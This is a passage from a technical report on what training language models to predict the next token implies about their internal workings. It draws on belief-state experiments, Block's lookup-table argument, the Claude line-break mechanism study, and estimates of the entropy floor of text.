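The theory can in principle cover ordinary text, since a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can generate any distribution over sequences. For such text, the hidden state would have to include who is writing and what has happened. Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users as separate sources within the training data, so a predictor has to infer which source it is reading and what state that source is in. But nobody can write down such a model of human text, so researchers have looked for belief states in networks trained on small artificial sources.

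### Looking for belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the tokens of Mess3 and compared its activations with the beliefs that the update rule gives. They looked at the residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this network) that a transformer keeps for each position and that every layer reads from and adds to. They recorded these numbers and calculated the correct belief for every possible input, then used linear regression to find the plane in the 64-dimensional space that best matched the beliefs.

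The points in that slice formed the predicted fractal. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe usually gives, because the theory specified a complicated shape before anyone looked. The fractal appeared gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not always produce a fractal.

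The Mess3 result doesn't show whether the network tracks belief states or only its next-token forecast. In this source the two carry the same information, so a network that tracked only the forecast would show the same fractal. RRXOR separates them, because many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next token. For every pair of belief states, the researchers compared the distance between them inside the network with the distance between the correct beliefs and with the distance between the correct next-token forecasts. They report an R² of 0.95 for beliefs and 0.31 for next-token forecasts, where 1 means that one set of distances accounts perfectly for the other. The network had therefore kept distinctions between belief states that made no difference to the token it was about to predict.

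Shai and colleagues didn't find the RRXOR beliefs in any single layer, including the final one. They could read them only from all the layers together. This makes sense, because the final layer at each position has to produce only the next-token forecast, and information about later tokens can disappear before then. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries a single state forward, so if it predicts perfectly, that state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A transformer can look back at earlier positions at every step, and Shai and colleagues say that the theory's implication for transformers is much less obvious. They treat it as a hypothesis that their results support.

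The experiments were also small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while a modern model's vocabulary has 50,000 or more tokens. The researchers did not test whether the network computed its forecasts from the beliefs. They cite a transformer, built by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves RRXOR perfectly without any linear representation of the beliefs.

### Larger beliefs and larger models

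*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later filled some of these gaps by examining how transformers trained on Mess3 arrive at their beliefs. The final layer again matched the predicted fractal, but a different fractal appeared earlier in the network, after the attention step, in which each position collects information from earlier ones. The exact rule updates the belief one token at a time, whereas attention adds up contributions from past tokens, with weights that shrink with distance. The network therefore reaches nearly correct beliefs by a different method that fits its architecture.

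A more serious worry was that a belief over all the possible situations behind ordinary text would need far more numbers than any network has in its residual stream. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied one way around this. They combined five independent sources, each with three latent dimensions, into a single stream of tokens, and gave the network no indication that the sources existed. A full joint belief would cover 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations and vary in 242 dimensions. But because the sources are independent, five separate two-dimensional beliefs contain the same information in ten dimensions.

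The trained transformers used the smaller representation, which keeps a separate belief about each source. About eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and each source had its own, nearly separate set of directions. Larger networks, with room for the full joint belief, did the same. Replacing a fraction of the tokens with random ones makes the five beliefs depend on one another, so keeping them separate loses information. The networks still moved to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded into more dimensions, which lowered their loss. Training therefore finds the smaller representation early, even when it isn't enough for perfect prediction. The design shares a weakness with the Mess3 experiment, because each source's belief corresponds exactly to the forecast for that source's next output.

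The sources of ordinary text often react to each other, as people do in conversation. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) tested a simple version of this by training a transformer on two small artificial processes that respond to each other's outputs. By the end of training, a linear probe recovered the correct belief about each process separately, with an R² of at least 0.992.

All of these networks learned from artificial sources. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to work out the source from the letters alone. The researchers designed 30 of the 40 sources for the study, so those sources are unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

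The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes then recovered the correct beliefs, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the next-token probabilities could explain. For a third family, the result depended on the details of the source. For the fourth, Mess3, no linear probe can distinguish the beliefs from the next-token probabilities.

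Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten positions to correspond to a different belief. The models' forecasts moved towards those the new belief implies, and random beliefs did not have this effect. The 2024 work did not include such an experiment. But the next-token forecast is part of the belief, so the change may have worked through that part alone. The researchers could alter the rest of the belief and detect the change in later layers, but could not establish whether it affected predictions beyond the next token.

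The language models were also far from ideal. Typical predictions from the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were about as good as those of a predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters. The activations seemed to contain more information than the final output used. These results show that ordinary language models reading an unfamiliar source can have internal states that approximate those of the ideal predictor. They don't show that the models hold beliefs of this kind about a detective novel, where nobody can calculate the correct belief for comparison.

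### The cost of treating two situations alike

Computational mechanics describes what a predictor has to remember about a text. We can also ask which differences in the world it has to respect. The theorem of Dalla Riva that an earlier section mentioned answers this with an exact formula. Let $W$ be the true state of the world, $C$ the context and $Y$ the next token. An encoding gives each world state a code $X$, and it may give two states the same code. With the best possible use of the code, the average loss is

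$$L^* \;=\; H(Y \mid C, W) \;+\; I(Y; W \mid C, X)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the next token when we know both the context and the true state. The second term is the information that the true state would still add if we had only the code. It is zero only if any two states that share a code give the same next-token probabilities in every context with nonzero probability in training.

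Suppose a disease has two equally common forms. In some context, the next word is either "fever" or "rash", and it is "fever" in 90% of cases of the first form and 10% of cases of the second. A predictor whose code separates the two forms has an average loss of 0.47 bits. One that merges them can do no better than 50/50, which gives a loss of 1 bit, or 0.53 bits more. If only one context in a thousand is like this, merging raises the average loss by about 0.0005 bits per token. The ideal predictor still has to make the distinction, but a real network under pressure to be simple may drop it.

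Dalla Riva checked the formula on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating the language of the text as the world state. As the set of contexts grew, the number of language groups they could separate rose from one to five, and the extra loss from merging languages matched the formula. The test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that training finds the best encoding.

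The formula's floor can be lower than the entropy floor of a text model, because the formula assumes that the encoding starts from the true state of the world, whereas a language model has only the text. Suppose that nothing earlier in the case history indicates which form of the disease the patient has. Then the ideal predictor of text has a loss of 1 bit on "fever" or "rash", and greater intelligence would not reduce it. Dalla Riva's floor for the same word is 0.47 bits. The extra 0.53 bits come from a lack of evidence rather than a flaw in the predictor. The 1.58 bits of extra loss that a reader of the Zero-One-Random process has at the start come from the same lack of evidence about the true state.

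Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, gives a matching result for a predictor that has only the text. If a network's internal state is the same for two pasts with different next-token probabilities, no later processing of that state can separate them. The excess loss is then the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each past's true next-token probabilities and the average of those probabilities over all pasts that share that state. This loss is measured from the true entropy floor, so an ideal predictor does reach zero.

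Hong's condition applies to one position at a time, and Hong notes that being sufficient for the next token is weaker than being sufficient for the whole future. A state that merged "01" with "10" would satisfy the condition at that position. So a perfect predictor that can't reread the text has to keep the causal state, while one that can reread it needs only enough information at each position to get the next token right, plus access to the earlier text.

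### States that no text can separate

Dalla Riva calls two world states "linguistically equivalent" if no text can separate them. For example, two worlds might differ only in the number of pebbles on a beach that nobody ever visits or writes about. Someone who walked along the beach could count the pebbles, but a perfect predictor of text does not need to distinguish the two worlds.

A predictor may also fail to separate two states because its training text never touches on the difference. Dalla Riva proves that more text can fix this. If some context would distinguish the two states, adding it to the training data makes the distinction affect the loss, and adding further contexts never removes an existing distinction. What larger training sets could achieve therefore depends heavily on whether missing distinctions reflect a limit of language or a gap in the data.

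In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which involves things outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

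According to Dalla Riva's analysis, the octopus's failure with the bear need not reveal a limit of text. The octopus has read only the messages of two people, who had apparently never discussed fighting off animals. Other texts describe bears, sticks and weapons, and would help a learner distinguish situations that the octopus confuses. The octopus is also far from a perfect predictor, which would give the right probabilities for the reply to a plea nobody had sent before. The story is therefore a better argument about what a learner can pick up from limited text than about what perfect prediction would require.

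In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) dispute the view of meaning behind this scepticism. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to others, and that a language model can capture these relations without contact with the objects. Someone who has never seen a bear can still know that bears are heavy, dangerous animals with claws, and can use that knowledge to reason about fending one off with sticks.

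Bender and Koller could answer that knowing how "bear" relates to other words still doesn't connect it to bears. This matters for the ideal-predictor claim only if the missing connection could ever change what somebody writes. If it could, a predictor would lower its loss by tracking whatever produces the change. Otherwise, a system could predict every text perfectly without the connection, and its loss would not show that anything was missing.

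## Would perfect prediction settle how the model works inside?

Suppose a model predicted perfectly, with zero excess loss on every possible text. We would know that any information it discarded was irrelevant to predicting the rest of the text, because a perfect predictor must keep track of the causal state. We would know much less about how it computes its probabilities from the text.

### A table with perfect predictions

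In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to show how little we could infer about a system's inner workings from its behavior. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says.

Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a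 toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand.

We can turn Block's machine into an ideal predictor by giving it a giant table, where each row holds one possible context and the true probability of every token that could follow it. The table's average loss equals the entropy floor. On the last page of a detective novel, it gives the right probability to each suspect's name, and if the clues had pointed to a different culprit, the machine would use a different row with different probabilities. In that sense, its predictions reflect the causes of the text. But the machine only looks up a row and outputs it. It never infers who had the key to the library, and it has no internal state that tracks the events of the story.

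Philosophers disagree about why Block's machine lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, attributes the lack to the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This dispute is about what intelligence is, and it doesn't affect the narrower point that a table and a very different procedure can make identical predictions. Block also doesn't think that intelligence requires human-like processing. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but have a different psychology, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

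### What limits of size and data rule out

Nobody could build Block's machine, and he considers this objection. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If $10^{15}$ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

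The objection is stronger for language models, because they have to fit on real computers and learn from real text. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{15}$ possible contexts of just three tokens, or a thousand for every token in a trillion-token corpus. There are about $10^{500}$ contexts of a hundred tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any corpus to cover or any network to store. A network that predicts new text well must therefore use the same parameters for many contexts, by exploiting regularities they share.

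These limits rule out the complete table, but they don't determine which regularities the network uses. A network might combine some memorised passages with general rules. Block suggests a similar hybrid, which combines a modest store of conversations with some tricks from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum. That program imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words, so a sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block thinks this hybrid might do as well in conversation as most people, who get bored and lose track. He concedes that such tricks only postpone the point at which the store becomes impossibly large.

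A procedure that needs no such store can still work in an unexpected way. Block imagines a computer that predicts what a philosopher will type by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. It can continue for years by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block holds that this computer is not doing philosophy, though he says the point takes some discussion. His verdict is easier to dispute than the one about the table, because every step in the philosopher's thinking has a counterpart somewhere in the calculation. But the computer works very differently from a friend who correctly guesses the next sentence by knowing the philosopher's opinions.

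### Two kinds of network with the same loss

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) gives a small example with real networks. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and makes 20 moves, each left, right, up or down. In the simplest version, the walker must finish where it started, and all routes that do so are equally likely. The moves are the tokens, and the networks learn to predict each move, up to the eighth, from the ones before it.

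The order of the past moves doesn't matter for prediction. After "right, right, up, down" or "up, right, down, right", the walker is two squares to the right of the start with 16 moves left. In both cases, the ideal predictor gives 31.6% to left, 19.1% to right, and 24.6% each to up and down. There are two harder versions. In one, the walker may finish at either of two points, and in the other, it has to avoid obstacles.

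The researchers trained 36 transformers and 60 recurrent networks, which can't look back at earlier tokens as transformers can. Both types reached the lowest possible loss almost exactly, except that the smallest recurrent networks fell short in the version with obstacles. The transformers made their predictions in two stages. In the first attention step, each past move contributed a vector, with opposite vectors for opposite moves. The average of these vectors gave the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves so far. This displacement and a measure of elapsed time explained most of the variation in the activations at that point (R² between 0.86 and 0.99). Later layers turned the position into a forecast.

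Linear probes could also recover the walker's position from the recurrent networks, but the same quantities accounted for much less of the variation, with an R² between 0.48 and 0.79. The recurrent networks mixed the position with other information and never isolated it as a separate stage. They still had to keep it in some form, because the researchers had placed obstacles so that at three different squares the walker could only move up or down, with equal chances. The later moves from those squares differ, so a recurrent network that confused them would make worse predictions later on. Perfect prediction therefore determined what the recurrent networks had to remember, but not how they arranged it.

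The transformers kept the three squares apart at that moment, although they could have looked back at the earlier moves instead. The researchers' explanation is that a transformer can easily compute the position by averaging over past moves. The simplest version has only 21,844 possible contexts, and even the rarest appeared hundreds of times in training. The largest transformers had about 1.6 million parameters, enough to store a table of forecasts, yet they computed the position. This suggests that training can favour a general method even when a network has enough parameters and data to learn a table instead. But the evidence comes from a tiny artificial world, and the researchers didn't test the networks on walks unlike those in training.

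### What the objective explains

The table and both types of network show that systems with the same objective and loss can work differently inside. Many people still draw conclusions about how language models work from the fact that developers train them to predict the next token.

The fact that a language model predicts the next token doesn't imply that it only memorises or can't handle unfamiliar cases. *against llm reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that describing models as "just" predicting the next token contains some truth, but objects that people use such descriptions to bring in these further claims. Some also conclude from the description that a model doesn't really think. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), a blog post opposing this argument, lists its usual conclusions: the model can't do some task, isn't doing cognition or is only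 guessing. Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as a proponent of the "just" view, calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about what the models do, but also finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the models haven't seen before.

Others conclude that a model is fundamentally a predictor because training rewards prediction. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suggests this conclusion in its title. The reader who objected that the post defends only a claim about the training task called this a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer asserts something bold but defends only something modest. The same reader linked the issue to the phrase "reward is not the optimization target", meaning that a system trained with rewards need not seek reward.

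Every language model is a predictor in the minimal sense that it outputs a probability for each possible next token, and so is the table. If "at heart" means that the internal steps all consist of guessing what comes next, we can establish that only by examining those steps.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers the argument that language models are "just" predicting text by distinguishing the process that shaped a system from what the system does when it runs. Biologists make the same distinction about organs. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts, since animals with better circulation left more offspring, but to find out how a heart pumps we have to look at its valves and muscle. Alexander suggests that children learn addition partly because it predicts what the teacher says after "three plus three is". But someone adding two numbers uses steps such as carrying the one rather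 than guessing what a teacher would say.

Alexander's analogy shows that being trained to predict text doesn't rule out thinking, but it doesn't show that the models think. Natural selection produced reflexes as well as reasoning, and training on prediction could produce shallow phrase-matching as well as a model of the world. Alexander also makes the stronger claim that the structures prediction creates in humans and AIs "look like good, normal thinking", which only evidence from inside the models could support.

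Grzankowski and colleagues have two further arguments against the "just" view. One is about function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it for play. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and have hardly changed it, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. Developers fine-tune language models to answer questions and give advice, which makes the models more like Play-Doh. This argument is about what a model is for and, like Alexander's, appeals to the model's history, so it doesn't show how the model works inside. By this argument, a model with no training beyond next-token prediction would still be just a next-token predictor.

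The other argument draws on a debate in biology. Richard Dawkins and others held that natural selection acts only on genes, and their critics replied that this leaves out how genes work together in a genome and an organism. Grzankowski and colleagues think that next-token prediction likewise describes how a model assembles a text but leaves out the learned structure that makes the text coherent. Unlike the argument about function, this one could apply to a model that has had only its initial training. But their main evidence for this structure is that attention draws on many earlier tokens, which shows what information a network can use but not what it computes from that information.

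Developers can also extend a model's abilities while it remains a next-token predictor. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which lets OpenAI's Codex model query online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. It still produces one token after another, but some of the tokens form database requests.

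### How Claude predicts a line break

The line-break experiment that Alexander cites gives a detailed example of a mechanism that nobody would have derived from the objective. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. People can see when they are running out of room on a line, but a language model receives only a series of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each one contains.

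In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten more characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the text breaks the line first. From the objective alone, we could work out that a good predictor has to estimate the length of the current line, the maximum width and the length of the next word, but not how Claude represents or compares these quantities.

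Claude represents the number of characters so far on a six-dimensional curve, with nearby counts at nearby points. The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. A straight line would put 150 different counts either too close together to tell apart or too far out for the network to handle, and separate dimensions would take up too much room. Several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that collect information from earlier tokens, build the curve together. The earliest ones roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four characters, then adjust for unusually long or short tokens.

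Claude represents the width of the line on another curve. An attention head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full, and the head then attends to the previous line break. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Claude combines several heads with different offsets. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word Claude expects, "aluminum", and predict a line break before it if it won't fit.

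Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. When they replaced the representation of 42 characters with that of another count, Claude's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Deleting the dimensions that carry the count seriously worsened only the predictions of line breaks.

The researchers first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress because they didn't know what to look for. For example, they had not thought to separate the current count from the line width, and had not expected to find the width only at the line-break tokens. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, which might have suggested that Claude stores it along a straight line. They found the curves only after using a method that splits activations into simpler features and does not require specifying those features in advance.

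The mechanism also has a weakness that correct predictions would never have revealed. In files that record changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where the character count may have to start again. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and Claude's prediction of a line break got worse. They also tried 180 pairs of characters, and most left the line break as the top prediction. A perfect predictor would not make mistakes like this, so it would not provide this kind of evidence about how it works.

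This is one task, and the researchers chose it because Claude does it well and the right answer is easy to check. They describe the geometry of the counting in detail, but not how Claude comes to expect the word "aluminum", which is the part that depends on meaning.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested open models for the same ability. GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that the difference comes from how much fixed-width text each model saw in training. Most of the stronger models represented the count along a similar curve, but the layer where a probe read it best ranged from the third to the eighteenth, whereas Claude already had it in its first layers. These models differ in their predictions as well as their workings, so the comparison is less clean than the one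 between the two types of grid-walker network. T-Tech also relied on probes and did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the open models compare the count with the line width as Claude does.

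## What follows for a trained model whose predictions are imperfect?

Claude and the open models all make mistakes about line breaks, and every trained model makes mistakes about text in general. Theorems about ideal predictors therefore don't apply directly to trained models. Two arguments still connect the training objective to real networks. One is based on the minimum of the loss, which no network reaches, and the other on the slope of the loss, which shows how a network could still improve from its current state.

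### The minimum and the slope

A predictor with the minimum possible loss must distinguish between pasts whenever the difference changes what is likely to come next. If a trained network's loss is above that minimum, failing to make a particular distinction may be the reason. We can therefore conclude that the network makes that distinction only if its excess loss is smaller than the loss that failing to make it would add.

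The argument from the slope doesn't depend on how close the network is to perfection. Suppose a network gives each of ten suspects in a detective novel an equal chance of being the culprit. Using the clues to narrow the field to five lowers its loss on the culprit's name by 1 bit. Narrowing the field to two lowers the loss by another 1.3 bits, and identifying the culprit lowers it by 1 more. These reductions are the same whether or not an average reader could have made the inferences.

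In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader pointed out that practically every task rewards improvement beyond human ability, including chess and calculating digits of pi. The prediction objective also keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but we can't predict from this alone that a network will improve.

We also can't assess whether predicting text is "harder than being a human" without specifying how well each task must be done. One reader compared predicting a human retina's signals well enough to function as a typical person with predicting the next word on the internet almost perfectly. The first is clearly easier, but only because its standard is much lower.

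"Slope" can also mean either that a better predictor exists or that small changes to the network's parameters lead towards one. Training needs the second, because it adjusts the parameters in small steps. The Random-Random-XOR source, whose third bit depends on whether the first two match, shows how a better predictor can exist without small changes leading towards it. A predictor's loss on the third bit stays at 1 bit until it uses both of the first two, so remembering only one doesn't help. Shai and colleagues' transformer did learn this source, so training can sometimes overcome the obstacle, but the early steps of a longer chain of reasoning may not reduce the loss.

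The slope thus supports the incentive claim and the no-ceiling claim. Whether training moves a network in the rewarded direction depends partly on how much each improvement lowers the loss.

### The value of knowledge in bits

To find how much a piece of knowledge lowers a model's average loss, we multiply the loss it saves when it matters by how often it matters. Naming the culprit among ten equally likely suspects saves $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If this happens once in a novel of 100,000 tokens, the average saving is about 0.000033 bits per token.

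The next table shows how much a model could reduce its prediction loss on several examples from earlier in the report. The reductions follow from the probabilities in each example, but the frequencies are assumptions.

| Knowledge | Saving when it matters | Assumed frequency | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which form of a disease the patient has | 0.53 bits | 1 in 1,000 tokens | 0.00053 bits |
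| Who "they" are in the councilmen sentence | 1 bit | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Which of ten suspects is guilty | 3.3 bits | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000033 bits |
| The smaller factor of a product of two-digit primes | 4.4 bits | 1 in 100 million | 0.000000044 bits |

These are tiny amounts compared with a model's total loss. The hundred-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla example has an excess loss of about 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits, per token. Over a 100,000-token novel, that adds up to about 36,000 bits, of which the culprit's name accounts for 3.3. A network could lower its loss far more by getting slightly better at punctuation than by learning to identify the culprit.

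Training still takes the culprit's name into account, even though it has little effect on the average loss. When the name comes up in training, a bad guess affects the parameters as much as an equally bad guess about a comma. The ability to work out the culprit may also help predict court reports, medical cases and accounts of software bugs, which would reduce the loss further. A network that can recall the endings of famous novels saves the same 3.3 bits on each of them without learning anything that helps elsewhere. So the average loss gives a reason to learn general skills, but only in proportion to how much they reduce the loss across all texts.

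### What a small average loss can hide

Suppose we somehow knew that a model's average excess was only 0.01 nats per token. The model might be slightly wrong everywhere, for instance by giving 57% and 43% to two equally likely tokens. Or it might be perfect on 999 of every thousand tokens and have an excess of 10 nats on the last one. If that token was practically certain, the model gave it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Both models have the same average, but only the second might have missed something essential about the text.

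The average excess limits how common large errors can be, because the excess is never negative in any context. With an average of 0.01 nats, at most one context in a hundred can have an excess of 1 nat or more, and at most one in a thousand can have 10 or more. Pinsker's inequality also implies that the probabilities the model gives to any set of next tokens are off by at most about 7 percentage points on average. These limits still allow a model to be badly wrong about the culprit in every mystery story, because those predictions are a tiny share of all the predictions it makes.

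Small errors also add up over a passage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution over whole passages and the model's equals the sum of the average excess losses at each token. An average excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. The true distribution then gives real passages of that length about 22,000 times the probability that the model gives them, measured by the geometric mean.

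Dalla Riva proves that an imperfect loss can still be low enough to show that a model keeps every distinction that helps predict the training text. The theorem depends on a gap, the smallest excess loss possible for a model that merges states that call for different predictions. If training brings the loss closer to the optimum than this gap, and there is enough data, the model very probably keeps all the distinctions. The theorem assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it keeps, and it doesn't establish that ordinary training gets this close.

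The required amount of data is enormous when the gap is small. Suppose there are only twenty possible states of the world, the gap is the 0.000033 bits of the culprit example, and no possible token has a probability below one in a million. For 95% confidence, Dalla Riva's formula requires about 25 trillion predictions, even if the training is otherwise perfect. The formula is deliberately conservative, so a network might learn the distinctions from much less data, but we could not prove from the loss that it had. The Chinchilla estimate of the excess, 0.25 nats, is about ten thousand times larger than this gap.

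A high loss also doesn't prove that a model is missing a distinction. Dalla Riva splits a model's excess loss into a part that comes from merging states and a part, called the decoding gap, that comes from failing to use distinctions the model does make. A model might register every clue but be unable to combine them in a single pass. Dalla Riva suggests that letting the model write out intermediate steps could reduce the decoding gap without changing which states it can distinguish.

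### Which distinctions a network gives up first

A network has limited room, so it can't keep every distinction that would lower its loss. Dalla Riva models this pressure by adding a cost for memory to the loss:

$$J \;=\; L^* + \beta\, H(X)$$

Here $L^*$ is the lowest average loss possible with a given code for the states of the world, $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to record the code, and $\beta$ is the weight given to each bit of memory relative to a bit of loss. A distinction is worth keeping only if it reduces the loss by more than $\beta$ bits for every bit of memory it uses.

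If a disease has two equally common forms, recording which one the patient has takes 1 bit of memory. In the example from the table, this reduces the loss by 0.00053 bits per token, so the distinction is worth keeping as long as $\beta$, the penalty per bit of memory, is below 0.00053. If one form accounts for only 1% of cases, recording the form takes 0.08 bits of memory and reduces the loss by 0.000025 bits per token. The distinction is then worth keeping only while $\beta$ is below about 0.00031. As $\beta$ rises, the code drops the distinction involving the rare form first.

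Dalla Riva calculated the best code for every penalty on memory, using translations of Dante's *Commedia* into seven languages and the *Communist Manifesto* into ten. The state to record was the language of the text. As the penalty rose, the code merged the distinctions that were least useful for the memory they took up. The order of the merges matched the theorem's step-by-step predictions exactly for the *Commedia* and with one exception for the *Manifesto*. These were exact calculations on small samples of text, not observations of networks in training. Dalla Riva also says that $J$ only models simplicity pressure and that training does not actually minimise it.

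In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues suggest that prediction breaks down into many separate skills, which networks learn in order of how much each lowers the loss. If the $k$-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(a+1)}$, the loss that remains after learning the first $n$ skills shrinks roughly as $n^{-a}$. With $a = 0.5$, halving the remaining loss takes four times as many skills. The total loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the network learns each skill suddenly. When they trained networks on an artificial task made of many small puzzles, some far more common than others, the networks tended to learn the common ones first.

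On this account, a network would learn very late a skill that only helps to identify murderers. But skills build on each other. A network can't weigh clues before it can follow who did what, and it may learn to weigh clues early if it has already learned everything else that the skill requires. So the number of bits a skill saves is only a rough guide to the order in which a network learns skills.

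Dalla Riva's experiments with small trained transformers show how strongly the training text shapes what a network learns. In one experiment, networks were trained to predict code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. When the training code had no brackets, the networks could not distinguish correctly nested brackets from shuffled ones. When a tenth of the training code contained brackets, their loss was 0.46 lower on the correct code than on the shuffled code. The difference rose to 0.78 when all the training code had brackets. Nobody had labelled any code as correct or incorrect, so the networks learned about nesting just by predicting the next token.

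In another experiment, transformers trained on English, French and German had a higher loss on Italian and Finnish, and a still higher loss on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in a script that nobody can read. The models also disagreed with each other more on these unfamiliar texts. Dalla Riva proves that two predictors can both reach the lowest possible loss on the training distribution and still disagree about contexts that never occur in it.

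Dalla Riva thinks that some important distinctions, such as whether a proof is valid or a program is correct, only weakly affect which token comes next. A network trained only on existing text may drop them. Later training on checkable answers can make the same distinctions valuable, so an improvement in a deployed model's reasoning need not come from better prediction of human text.

### Why nobody knows the floor

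Arguments from near-perfect prediction need an estimate of a model's excess loss, which is its loss minus the entropy of the text. Shannon estimated upper and lower bounds on that entropy by having people guess a text letter by letter. A subject's identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could recover the text from the number of guesses each letter took, so the entropy of those numbers is an upper bound on the entropy of the letters. For the lower bound, he calculated the lowest entropy the text could have if an ideal guesser needed the same numbers of guesses. When subjects knew the preceding hundred letters, his bounds put the entropy between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

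Language models have since lowered the upper bound to 0.71 bits per byte (*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*). Nobody has an equally solid lower bound, because testing existing predictors can't rule out a better one.

Extrapolation gives a lower estimate. The 2022 Chinchilla formula of Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues has a constant of 1.69 nats, or 2.44 bits, per token (Arora and Goyal quote it as 1.61 nats). At the 3.6 to 4.8 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues measured, this is 0.51 to 0.68 bits per character, so a model at 0.71 would have an excess of 0.03 to 0.20. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different collections of text and different tokenizers. But over the 400,000 or so characters of a long novel, even this range amounts to an uncertainty of about 68,000 bits, while the culprit's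 name accounts for only 3.3 bits.

Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text was still falling at contexts of ten thousand characters, so an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from shorter contexts would also be too high. We can't measure that minimum one context at a time either. To find out how uncertain the next word of a novel was, we would need many writers who had written exactly the same preceding pages, and only one writer has.

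### Predictions that no feasible network can make

The floor would be of limited use even if we knew it, because its definition ignores how much computation a prediction takes. Yudkowsky's example is a list of products, each followed by its prime factors, with the smaller one first. The product determines the factors, so their entropy given the product is zero and the ideal predictor always gets them right. If each prime has 125 digits, a predictor that can't factor the product has to spread its probability over about $3 \times 10^{122}$ possible primes, so its loss on the first factor is about 407 bits. The second factor is then easy to compute by dividing the product by the first.

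In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit product of two primes, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. At a billion operations per second, that is about $10^{20}$ operations. A network with a hundred billion parameters performs roughly $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ operations for each token. To factor the same number in one pass, it would need to be about a hundred million times larger or use a much faster method than any published.

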